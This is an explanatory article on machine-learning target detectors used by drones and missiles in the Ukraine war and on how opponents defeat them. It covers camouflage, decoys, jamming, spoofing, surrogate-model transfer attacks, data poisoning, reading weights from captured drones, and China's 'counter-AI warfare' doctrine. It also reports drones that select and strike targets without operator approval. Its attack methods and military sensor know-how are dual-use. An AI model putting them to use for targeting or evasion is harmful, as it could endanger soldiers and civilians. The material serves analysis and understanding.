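# Jamming, spoofing and deceiving machine-learning sensors in war, and the race of software updates

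## How machine-learning sensors find targets, and where they can be attacked

A machine-learning sensor uses a trained model, rather than a person or hand-written rules, to pick targets out of its data. In war the targets are mostly drones, vehicles, missiles and soldiers, and the data come from cameras, microphones, radars and radio receivers. The model that decides whether a target is present, and where, is called the detector. Soldiers use detectors to search drone video for hidden equipment, listen for approaching aircraft, and keep a drone on course toward a vehicle in the last seconds of the drone's flight.

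A countermeasure is anything one side does to make the other's sensors or weapons work less well. Camouflage nets and radio interference are countermeasures far older than machine learning. But a machine-learning detector is software fitted to examples. It makes mistakes that a human lookout would not, and its owners can replace it without changing the hardware. Most of the recent evidence on the contest between detectors and countermeasures comes from Ukraine, where both armies have fielded such systems since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

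### From sensor to decision

A sensor detects a target by the energy the target emits or reflects. A truck reflects sunlight and gives off engine heat. A drone's propellers hum, its body reflects part of a radar pulse, and its radio transmits. The pattern of light, heat, sound or radio energy that reveals a target is its signature. The sensor turns that energy into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the strength and delay of each radar echo.

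The model then reduces the numbers to features, measurements that help to separate a target from its surroundings. Engineers used to choose features by hand, but in a neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable weights, training determines the features. Early layers of an image network typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The network uses these features to calculate a score, often between 0 and 1, for each place where a target might be. The detector reports a target if the score is above a set level, called the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the operator's screen shows a box around a shape that scores 0.62 but not around one that scores 0.58. A person or a weapon then acts on the report.

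NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of a drone that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law had fitted with a camera and a microcomputer. The computer runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The pilot steered with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the software takes over for roughly the last 500 metres.

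Sources disagree about how far away a detector works. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study built on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, puts the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres earlier, and the best case at 2 kilometres. A Ukrainian drone maker cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reported that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both accounts could be right, because range depends heavily on the lens. At 500 metres, a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree view takes in a kilometre of ground, so a six-metre vehicle covers about eight pixels, which gives any model little to work with and leaves an enemy little to hide. A 30-degree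 lens puts nearly 29 pixels on the same vehicle.

### Training, and what lies outside it

The model learns what a tank looks like from labelled images rather than a written description. People draw a box around each target in thousands of images and name it. A program runs the images through the model, compares the output with these labels and adjusts the weights to shrink the error, repeating this many times. The model picks up whatever patterns separated the labelled targets from the background in those particular images. These will include sensible ones, like the outline of a turret, but may also include accidents of the collection, like wheel tracks in mud or the height from which most of the drones filmed.

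The training distribution is the range of examples used to train a model. An input unlike those examples is out of distribution, and the model's output for it is unreliable. For example, a model trained on summer footage may be given an image of a vehicle in snow at dusk, or of one under a kind of welded metal cage that did not exist when the footage was labelled. The model still produces a score, which may be too low for a real vehicle or too high for a heap of scrap, and nothing in the score shows that it is unreliable. A score of 0.9 can therefore be read as a 90 per cent chance of a target only if somebody has checked that such scores match outcomes in similar conditions.

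Combat footage cited by ISW shows one such failure in early 2024. A Russian Lancet-3, a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The video alone is not enough to tell whether the detector mistook the debris for the vehicle or the tracking software lost track of the vehicle.

Developers try to widen the training distribution with more varied data. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026), relaying Ukraine's defence ministry, describes Brave1 Dataroom, a protected collection of real combat data that more than 100 Ukrainian companies can use. The data come from visual and thermal sensors and cover different types of aerial target, weather and times of day. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, according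 to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. However, no amount of footage can include a cover that the enemy first fitted after the filming.

CSIS found that many Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, because these models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The training data probably covers a narrower range of examples, so a smaller change in a target or its surroundings would be enough to make it unfamiliar to the model.

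### Thresholds when targets are rare

With a lower threshold, the detector accepts weaker evidence, so it finds more of the real targets but also raises more false alarms (reports of a target where there is none). How bad this trade-off is depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

In an example with invented figures, a reconnaissance drone photographs a stretch of country and software cuts the pictures into 10,000 tiles, ten of which contain a vehicle.

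| Threshold | Vehicles found, of 10 | Share of empty tiles that raise a false alarm | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.1% | 10 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5% | 500 | 2% |

Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds two more vehicles and costs 90 more false alarms. At 0.5 the detector handles 99 per cent of the empty tiles correctly, which sounds excellent, and yet eleven of every twelve reports are wrong. There are simply so many empty tiles that 1 per cent of them swamps the nine vehicles. If $p$ is the share of tiles with a target, $h$ the share of targets that the detector finds and $f$ the share of empty tiles that set it off, then

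$$\text{share of reports that are real} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p = 0.001$, $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, this gives 8 per cent. The same detector gives 99 per cent on a test set in which half the tiles contain vehicles. A manufacturer could therefore honestly quote 99 per cent for a detector that gives a unit in the field only 8 per cent.

The right threshold depends on the use. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each report can check the 109 reports produced at a threshold of 0.5 in about 18 minutes, which may be worthwhile to find two more vehicles. One-way attack drones sent to strike every one of those reports would waste eleven of every twelve flights.

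The same table shows what an enemy gains by interfering. If nets and paint lower the scores so that only three vehicles pass 0.8 instead of seven, the detector's owner can lower the threshold to get them back, but will also get more false alarms. Suppose the enemy instead sets out 20 imitation vehicles that score as real ones do. At 0.8 the detector reports 14 of them, along with the seven real vehicles and ten ordinary false alarms, and the share of real reports drops from 41 to 23 per cent. Raising the threshold doesn't help, since it discards real vehicles at the same rate as imitations. Watching for longer doesn't help much either, because repeated video frames filter out random flickers but not a plywood tank that stays in view. The owner needs new information from a different sensor, retraining (fitting the model again with new examples added) or a person who looks more closely.

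### Where an enemy can interfere

The most obvious point of attack is the target's own appearance. Its crew can change its signature with nets, heat shields or paint, such as stripes on a truck. They can also create a false signature elsewhere with a decoy, which is an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target. A sensor that picks up an inflatable tank is working properly, and its picture is accurate, but the object is a decoy.

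A signal can be lost or corrupted on its way from the target to the sensor. Smoke blocks a camera's view, and engine noise can mask the sound of a propeller. With radio and radar, the enemy can also transmit signals of its own. Jamming drowns out the wanted signal with interference so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as an imitation satellite-navigation signal that makes a drone miscalculate its position. Operators can usually tell when a receiver is jammed because it has no usable signal, but a spoofed system may carry on for some time with no visible fault. A transmitter that imitates an aircraft's radar echo is both spoofing the radar and acting as a decoy.

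Jamming and decoys require different remedies. Fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable to the pilot, have no radio control signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable doesn't protect against decoys, because a pilot with a clear picture can still mistake an inflatable tank for a real one.

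A drone without a cable sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, so jamming that link cuts the pilot off from the drone. Developers have responded with onboard target lock, software that keeps the drone steering at a chosen target after the link is lost. The attack can then continue, but nobody can correct the lock if it shifts to the wrong object.

An enemy can also attack a model through its training data, though more slowly. Ukrainian companies take some training examples from their own operations and some from social media, according to CSIS, and an enemy has at least some influence over what appears in both. If a labeller mistakes a decoy for a real tank, the next model is trained on it as a real tank. An attacker who tried this on purpose could not rely on it working, because the developers decide which images to keep and the attacker never learns which they kept.

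The person who reads the output at the end of the chain often has far too much of it to read. Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches video from drones and fixed cameras, has detected 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to Ukrinform's *Thanks to AI, Ukrainian military detect 12,000 targets every week*. That is more than one a minute, day and night, and the figure doesn't show how many detections were false. The ministry also credits AI with saving analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spent looking for signs of the enemy in photographs and video, as the news site РБК-Україна reported in *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу*. Analysts who save time by reviewing only the detector's reports can reject a false alarm, but they have no chance to correct a miss, because the missed vehicle never appears on their screens.

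Even against false alarms, human operators may be a weaker check than they seem. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, argues in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, and gain little by overruling it even when they are right. Hoskins presents this as an argument rather than a measurement, but if he is right, an enemy who fools the detector will usually fool the operator too.

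### How far both armies relied on AI in late 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure includes drones that pilots fly by hand all the way to the target, so it does not measure AI use.

The best figures for AI itself count products, and none of the figures here show what share of strikes used AI. *Smart weapons* (August 2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use against Russian targets and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such capabilities, which implies that many still lacked them. Use has grown from a very low base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly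 2 million drones it built that year. As late as June 2025, ISW judged that neither side had used AI drones at scale. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying one model, made by The Fourth Law.

Russia's use of AI in sensors is harder to assess. *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (Костенко, 2026) reported in October that Russia uses AI to recognise targets and plan drone routes. The AI tools that Russia's defence ministry described in November are more for headquarters than for sensors. According to Infox.ru's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026), the ministry said they analyse the situation and support commanders' decisions, and that some were already in combat trials.

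On the Ukrainian side, a human normally still chose the target. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, and the ministry says a person makes the final decision to strike. Practice seems mostly to follow these rules. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, found in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. The Fourth Law's head of testing likewise told NPR that humans select the target. But this evidence consists of rules and makers' descriptions, and includes no count of exceptions.

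There has been at least one reported exception. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* magazine that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no operator link, set to attack whatever they found. Crews later inspected the area by drone and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls these statements the only evidence so far of soldiers killed in this way.

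Russia may routinely go further. According to ISW, its forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day in May 2025, in groups of two to six, and these drones could detect, classify and select their own targets and strike without an operator's approval. With no operator to check the target, a decoy would only have to fool the drone's model.

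## How an adversary learns what a sensing system can recognise

An army that wants to fool an enemy's detector needs to know what the detector responds to. If a drone's model recognises fuel tanks but not trucks, hiding the trucks under nets does nothing to fool it. It also helps to know whether the camera picks up heat, how high the confidence threshold is, and what the drone does when it finds no target. The owner keeps this secret, but a drone that runs its model on board carries the model into enemy territory, and the enemy can examine any drone that comes down intact.

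### Full access, queries and guesswork

With white-box access, an attacker has the model's layer arrangement and all its weights. The attacker can run the model as often as they like and calculate how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. This takes little computation, because a single calculation through the model's layers gives the answer for every pixel at once. Computing a pattern to hide a vehicle usually starts with this calculation.

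An attacker with black-box access cannot see inside the model. Some can still query it by submitting images and reading the scores or reports that come back. They have to find by trial and error what a white-box attacker can calculate. A colour image 640 pixels square contains 1.2 million numbers, so changing them one at a time would take 1.2 million queries. More efficient searches need far fewer, but often still thousands.

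In war, an adversary usually can't submit images to a sensing system to see what it recognises. The closest alternative is to leave a truck in a field and wait for a drone, and the only feedback is whether the drone attacks.

### Stand-in models

An attacker with no access to the enemy's model can train a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker can inspect, and test attacks on it. An attack designed on the surrogate transfers if it also works on the enemy's model.

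Transfer happens because models trained on similar pictures tend to pick up similar patterns, including accidental ones such as wheel tracks in mud. For small changes to an image, a simple approximation shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker makes a change of overall size $\varepsilon$, chosen to lower the surrogate's score as fast as possible. The real model's score then falls by about

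$$\varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $g$ is the list of the real model's sensitivities to each pixel, $\lVert g \rVert$ is its magnitude, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the surrogate's list. If the two models weigh the pixels the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the attack transfers fully. Two unrelated lists of 1.2 million numbers would typically have a cosine of about ±0.001, and the attack would do practically nothing. Similar training data puts the real cosine somewhere in between, and the attacker doesn't know where.

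Large, crude changes depend much less on how closely the surrogate matches the enemy's model. A net that hides a turret's outline removes evidence that human observers and almost any model rely on. An attacker with a poor surrogate is therefore probably better off with a crude countermeasure than a subtle one. The surrogate is still useful for ranking countermeasures. If one net lowers its scores much more than another, the first is probably the better choice, even though the surrogate cannot predict how many vehicles the enemy's drones will miss.

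Commercial software makes good surrogates easier to build. The Russian V2U, an attack drone that flies to its target without a pilot, reportedly uses a neural network called YOLOv5 (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). Anyone can download YOLOv5. Ukrainian engineers could train a copy on photographs of their own vehicles, taken from the height at which the V2U flies. They would not have Russia's training images, but developers commonly start from the weights published with such a network rather than from scratch. If both sides did so, their models would probably have more in common.

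### What attacks and brochures give away

An adversary can learn from watching a drone attack without capturing it, but this takes many observations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone attacks 60 per cent of the uncovered trucks it flies over and 30 per cent of the trucks under nets. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this difference from luck, observers would need to record about 42 passes over each kind of truck. They would have to include passes without an attack, which people are least likely to notice. Even then, a truck may have survived because the drone's battery was low or its camera was pointing elsewhere.

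Single incidents are even harder to interpret. Bondar describes a May 2025 case in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked together. This suggests that software chose the target, but it doesn't show whether the software responded to the vehicles, the people or both. A Ukrainian unit would need to know that to decide what to hide.

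Video can also mislead people about whether a weapon used a model. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone, publicised footage of a Lancet striking a fast Ukrainian naval drone. The footage seemed to show automatic guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied it told Bondar's team that the flight path looked more like a person steering.

Interviews and sales material sometimes reveal what a system can recognise. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the last stretch of an attack. Bondar could not trace the name in military sources but did find IRRA, software for ZALA's civilian drones that searches ordinary and thermal video for fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure. Bondar concludes that the Lancet uses the same underlying software. This is plausible but unproven, since the similar name is most of the evidence.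 If it is right, Ukraine has learned from a civilian brochure that the Lancet's software may be able to process thermal images, and ordinary paint offers little protection against thermal imaging.

Brochures are better evidence of how a product is designed than of whether it works. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no verifiable sign that anyone has fielded them. Kronshtadt's description of another product, Mushtra-E, is more useful to an enemy. The company says Mushtra-E retrains drone models at airbases and in field units and accepts only data from the customer's own aircraft. If that is accurate, misleading pictures planted on social media would not reach those models.

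### The V2U and the Jetson computers

Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* summarises what Ukraine's military intelligence published in June 2025 after taking apart a V2U. The drone's computer was a Chinese product built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module made for robots and computer vision. It also had a light-sensitive Sony image sensor, a rangefinder, a single GPS module, and a modem with SIM cards from Ukrainian mobile operators. The analysts took the single GPS module as a sign that Russia had largely given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. They thought the drone "likely" navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground.

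A Jetson shows that a drone could run a neural network and limits how large that network can be, but an adversary can learn almost nothing from it about what the network recognises. Calibre Defence points out that Western drone companies such as Helsing and Skydio use the same family of computers. The camera similarly limits the range at which any model could work.

Later captures strengthened the case that no person was choosing the targets. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* says that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as Flash, reported at least three V2Us with no modem and concluded that the drone now navigates and attacks by itself. A missing modem shows only that nobody can steer the drone in flight, since a drone that flies to a stored position and crashes there doesn't need one either. Target recognition is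 the better explanation because the V2U also has a powerful computer and a camera, and has attacked targets that were not on the planned route.

Beskrestnov also learned something about Russia's plans from captured V2Us. Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025) reported that he had found names in them for other versions of the drone: an attack drone, a reconnaissance drone that had just appeared on all fronts, and a courier that nobody had yet seen.

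The purpose of the painted markings on the V2U's wings is less clear. The drones fly in groups of six or seven at staggered heights, and when air defences hit one, the others scatter and regroup. Bondar suggests that each drone's camera recognises the others by their markings, but says this is an inference from images and behaviour. If investigators had the drone's model, they could test this by running it on pictures of marked and unmarked wings.

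Jetsons have since turned up in other Russian weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched Ukraine's official database of parts from Russian weapons and found nine Nvidia records among 6,377, in seven kinds of drone and missile. The records don't show how many individual weapons carry an Nvidia part. For some of these weapons, the evidence that the computer is used for target recognition is also weak. UNITED24 Media reported that a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed-type long-range drone "is believed" to enable target recognition, but that belief seems to be based on the presence of the hardware.

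The strongest evidence came from the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described a recovered Molniya that contained only a camera and a computer, and noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip it used. *The New York Times* then published an investigation on 24 August 2026, for which it had sent photographs of recovered hardware to Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. Much of the later reporting on Jetsons in Molniyas comes from this investigation. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises it, and Jackson relies on it for the Molniya.

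The investigation centred on a drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. According to Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, operators sent the drone toward the station, and software then selected a target during the final stretch of the flight. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and never reached a tank.

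The Insider reports that researchers also examined unencrypted data on a recovered module and found terrain images and code that listed the categories of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. This is far better evidence than a circuit board, because a defender can learn from it what to hide and what to imitate, though not how reliably the model recognises any of these objects or how high the threshold is.

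The investigators may have been able to find that out too. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link must carry its model's weights on board. If the weights were as unprotected as the list of categories, Ukraine had white-box access to that version of the model. The Insider mentions the images and the code but not the weights.

Bondar describes a simpler system on mass-produced versions of the Molniya, in which the operator picks a target and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. A decoy for that version has to fool the operator, at least until the lock, while a decoy for the version that recognises propane tanks has to be recognised by the model as a propane tank. The two drones may look much the same until investigators open the wreckage.

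Much of the V2U evidence comes from Ukraine's military intelligence and from Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence minister, so neither source is neutral. Nvidia's confirmation is more independent, but it covers only the hardware in the newspaper's photographs.

### The Hornet

By May 2026 Russian forces had captured a Hornet drone and reverse-engineered its hardware, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. The Hornet is a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply roads 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Russian engineers could use the hardware to build a similar airframe and estimate the distance at which the camera resolves a truck. But they did not have the proprietary software, so they could not tell which trucks it would recognise, or whether a net would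 stop it.

Euromaidan Press does not explain how anyone outside Russia knew that the software was missing, and a newer Russian report contradicts its account. On 6 December 2026, the Russian state news site Vesti published *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, which quoted Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone development centre. He said the centre had broken into the Hornet's "brain" and made it fly simulated missions, in which it found and destroyed targets, until the engineers fully understood how it worked. He said they had also accessed the protocols and data libraries that Ukraine's forces used.

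Kuzyakin offered no evidence in the report, and a drone developer speaking to state media has obvious reasons to exaggerate. But the method is believable, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Engineers who can feed artificial video to a working drone computer and watch its steering have query access, limited only by time. They could compare hundreds of simulated trucks in an afternoon, whereas observers in the field might wait weeks for 42 passes. They would still need to check the results against real trucks, because simulated scenes may be out of distribution for a model trained on real footage.

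### Encryption and erasure

A manufacturer can encrypt the stored model so that anyone who reads the memory chip without the key gets meaningless data. But the drone needs the key to run the model, and a drone with no radio link has to carry the key. If the key is in ordinary storage beside the model, whoever captures the drone gets both. A chip with a protected area for keys makes the key harder to extract. The launch crew could also load the key just before take-off into memory that is erased when the power fails, so a wreck with a dead battery would hold the model only in encrypted form.

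Erasure needs a trigger, such as a hard landing. A drone that loses power when it is hit may never carry out the command. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the chip until new data replace them. Wiping the short key to an encrypted model is quicker than overwriting the whole model and makes it just as unreadable, provided no copy of the key survives.

Encryption often reduces white-box access to query access. A captured drone that still starts up will decrypt its model, and engineers can then test the model with artificial video without seeing the weights. If the key is loaded at launch, the drone cannot decrypt the model after its battery dies. Software cannot hide the camera, the computer or the lack of an antenna, and observers can still record what other drones of that type attack.

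Another solution is to keep the model off the drone. If the software of Ukraine's Avengers platform runs on computers behind the front, the enemy can't get its detectors by capturing a drone. But the drone then has to send its video over a link that the enemy may be able to jam.

### China's "counter-AI warfare"

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treats the enemy's AI as a target in its own right. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes this approach, which PLA writers call "counter-AI warfare". The military newspaper *PLA Daily* divides it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argues that attacking all three at once is most reliable.

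For sensors, the attacks on data matter most. Troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, with coatings and with transmitters that imitate a different vehicle. They may even copy the vibration of that vehicle's engine. The doctrine also includes inserting corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and manoeuvres that depart from the patterns a model was trained on. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to flooding the enemy's receivers with electromagnetic noise, so that its computers waste processing power on it.

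In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills and had its pilots tell them apart. *PLA Daily* has also called for commanders to practise overruling their own AI when it is wrong, using simulations that include deception.

In an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force used AI-assisted targeting to strike what it took for the Red Force's artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, and the Red Force had added false signatures of units and troops. Blue's own fire revealed its positions, and the exercise controllers ruled that it had already lost more than half its firing units. The exercise is weak evidence about counter-AI methods. The account of the ruse comes from the winning commander and doesn't separate the mistakes of Blue's models from those of its officers, and decoy guns fooled artillery observers long before neural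 networks existed.

Chinese companies sell plenty of suitable equipment:

| Firm | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Huaqin Technology | Camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras |
| Yangzhou Spark | Nets, coatings, smoke generators, radar reflectors and signature simulators |
| JX Gauss | Full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | False target signals and radar decoy rounds |
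| RealAI | Software that automatically builds test cases to fool a model |

Most of these products would also work on human observers, so a catalogue full of them doesn't show that the PLA understands any particular enemy model. RealAI's software is the most specific to machine learning. The company markets it as a defensive tool for testing how robust a customer's own model is. An attacker could run the same kind of test on a surrogate, but the results would be useful only to the extent that the surrogate resembled the enemy's model.

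Defense One gives no measurements, such as how often a detector misreads a coated vehicle. There is somewhat better evidence of what the PLA tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which fits experiments better than equipment for whole armies. None was for a major weapons system.

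The requests also show how much an army can reveal in public. The PLA published them to attract commercial firms, and Probasco and colleagues thought it was strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities. Many of the requests were for ways to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, which gives the US Navy some idea of the signatures it will need to hide.

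## Paint, tyres and decoys against cameras

An army can disguise its vehicles from cameras without knowing anything about the enemy's model. Changing a truck's appearance enough makes it unlike the pictures the model learned from, whatever they were. But the people applying the disguise cannot check whether it works. Russian soldiers have faced this problem since late May 2026, when supply trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began to appear in occupied Ukraine.

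### The striped trucks

The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, published on 1 June, identified two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural heavy trucks. One had broad, roughly straight zebra stripes, and the other had swirling shapes like leaves. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

The trucks needed protection because Ukraine had started attacking them far behind the front. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, described a "middle strike" campaign against Russian supplies up to 200 kilometres from the fighting. One weapon was the Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), Oko Gora, a project that works from public sources, counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. Russian war bloggers were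 calling the main road to Crimea "the road to hell".

Paint might help by making a vehicle look unlike the pictures a model was trained on. For Russian vehicles, the obvious cues for a model to learn are forest-green paint and the "Z" that marks the invasion force. If the training pictures include no striped trucks, the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on the detector, Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, also said that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution".

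De Cubber added that military detectors have to be narrow, so a model trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military. This probably makes paint more useful against them. The drones search for targets on roads that civilians also use, and many civilians drive KAMAZ trucks, so colour and markings may be much of what distinguishes a target from a grain lorry. A model that ignored paint would be harder to fool with stripes, but it would also flag grain lorries as targets.

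Reporters called the scheme "dazzle" after the ship camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917. A submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading before firing a torpedo, and Wilkinson's painted shapes made that estimate less accurate. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, relays an objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that target-recognition software doesn't depend on those measurements. That is true, but it only shows that the name is inaccurate. Any effect the stripes have on a detector comes from making the truck look unfamiliar, and the detector may still judge its speed accurately.

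There is also no sign that anyone computed the patterns against a particular model, as an attacker does with an adversarial patch.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. Satellite images from late August 2023 showed Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages, and later pictures showed tyres on other types of aircraft. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour, but The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and confuse missiles that use image matching. As it approaches, such a missile compares its camera's view with stored images of the target and steers toward the match. Ukraine had recently received two models of this kind, Storm Shadow and SCALP, both with infrared cameras. A layer of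 rubber changes the pattern of heat across the wing, which could make the match worse even if the missile has no neural network.

The best-known explanation came a year later from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. With tyres on top of the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane from above. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but the quoted remarks concern the effect on models rather than what Russian commanders intended. They also include no figures, and Moore was using the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" in a talk about training data.

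In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) found tyre-covered aircraft among the targets. In two clips, drones land on the radar domes of A-50 surveillance planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what look like sandbags. Satellite imagery cited in Meduza's *Ukraine’s Security Service releases new drone footage of attacks* (2025) indicated that at least four Tu-95s burned at one base.

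The raid hardly tested the tyres, so it doesn't show that they failed. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, with the same number of operators, and a person can still recognise a bomber covered in tyres. Tyres could make more difference to a drone that had lost its operator. According to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, the SBU said that when drones lost their link, they used AI to continue along planned routes. But the SBU's clips seem to be live video from the drones, so they would mostly show the ones that still had a link.

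### Outlines, inflatables and plywood

Russia also painted false aircraft on the ground. The War Zone reported in *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* that outlines of Tu-95s appeared at Engels-2 in September 2023, one of them with painted tyres. Africk, in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, found more in satellite images of other bases, including at least two at Hvardiiske in Crimea. Africk thought they were easy to spot in sharp images but might fool attack drones that recognise aircraft shapes with basic cameras. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, also said their likely purpose was to fool such drones, in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024).

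An aeroplane painted on the ground is flat and casts no shadow. Andriy Yusov, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence, told the Kyiv Post that the trick needs a low-resolution image taken from a precise angle, and that missing details and shadows expose it in sharper images. A real Tu-95 stands about 12 metres tall, so with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon its tail casts a shadow 21 metres long. That shadow would span seven pixels in an image with three-metre pixels, where its absence is easy to overlook, and 42 in one with half-metre pixels. From a drone diving at a shallow angle, a real bomber would also look different because its tail rises above its wings.

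Russian crews also spoiled some of the painted decoys by landing helicopters on them. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) includes a British defence ministry image of an attack helicopter parked on a painted Su-30 fighter in Crimea.

Inflatable and wooden decoys have height and cast shadows, and a heater inside one can imitate an engine's heat. But a lack of activity can still reveal that they are fake. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that nobody would take an inflatable F-35 for a real one unless it also imitated the jet's signature and "pattern of life", meaning the routine of crews, vehicles and flights around it.

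There is little evidence on how many weapons have been used on such decoys. Africk told Business Insider of "several examples of munitions being used on decoy aircraft", but this remark doesn't include a count or indicate whether software or a person chose the target. Some decoys have fooled people. In the summer of 2023, Russian troops assaulted a false position that Ukraine's National Guard had set up with a dummy Stugna anti-tank launcher, according to Online.UA's *Russians are increasing the number of decoy aircraft at airfields*.

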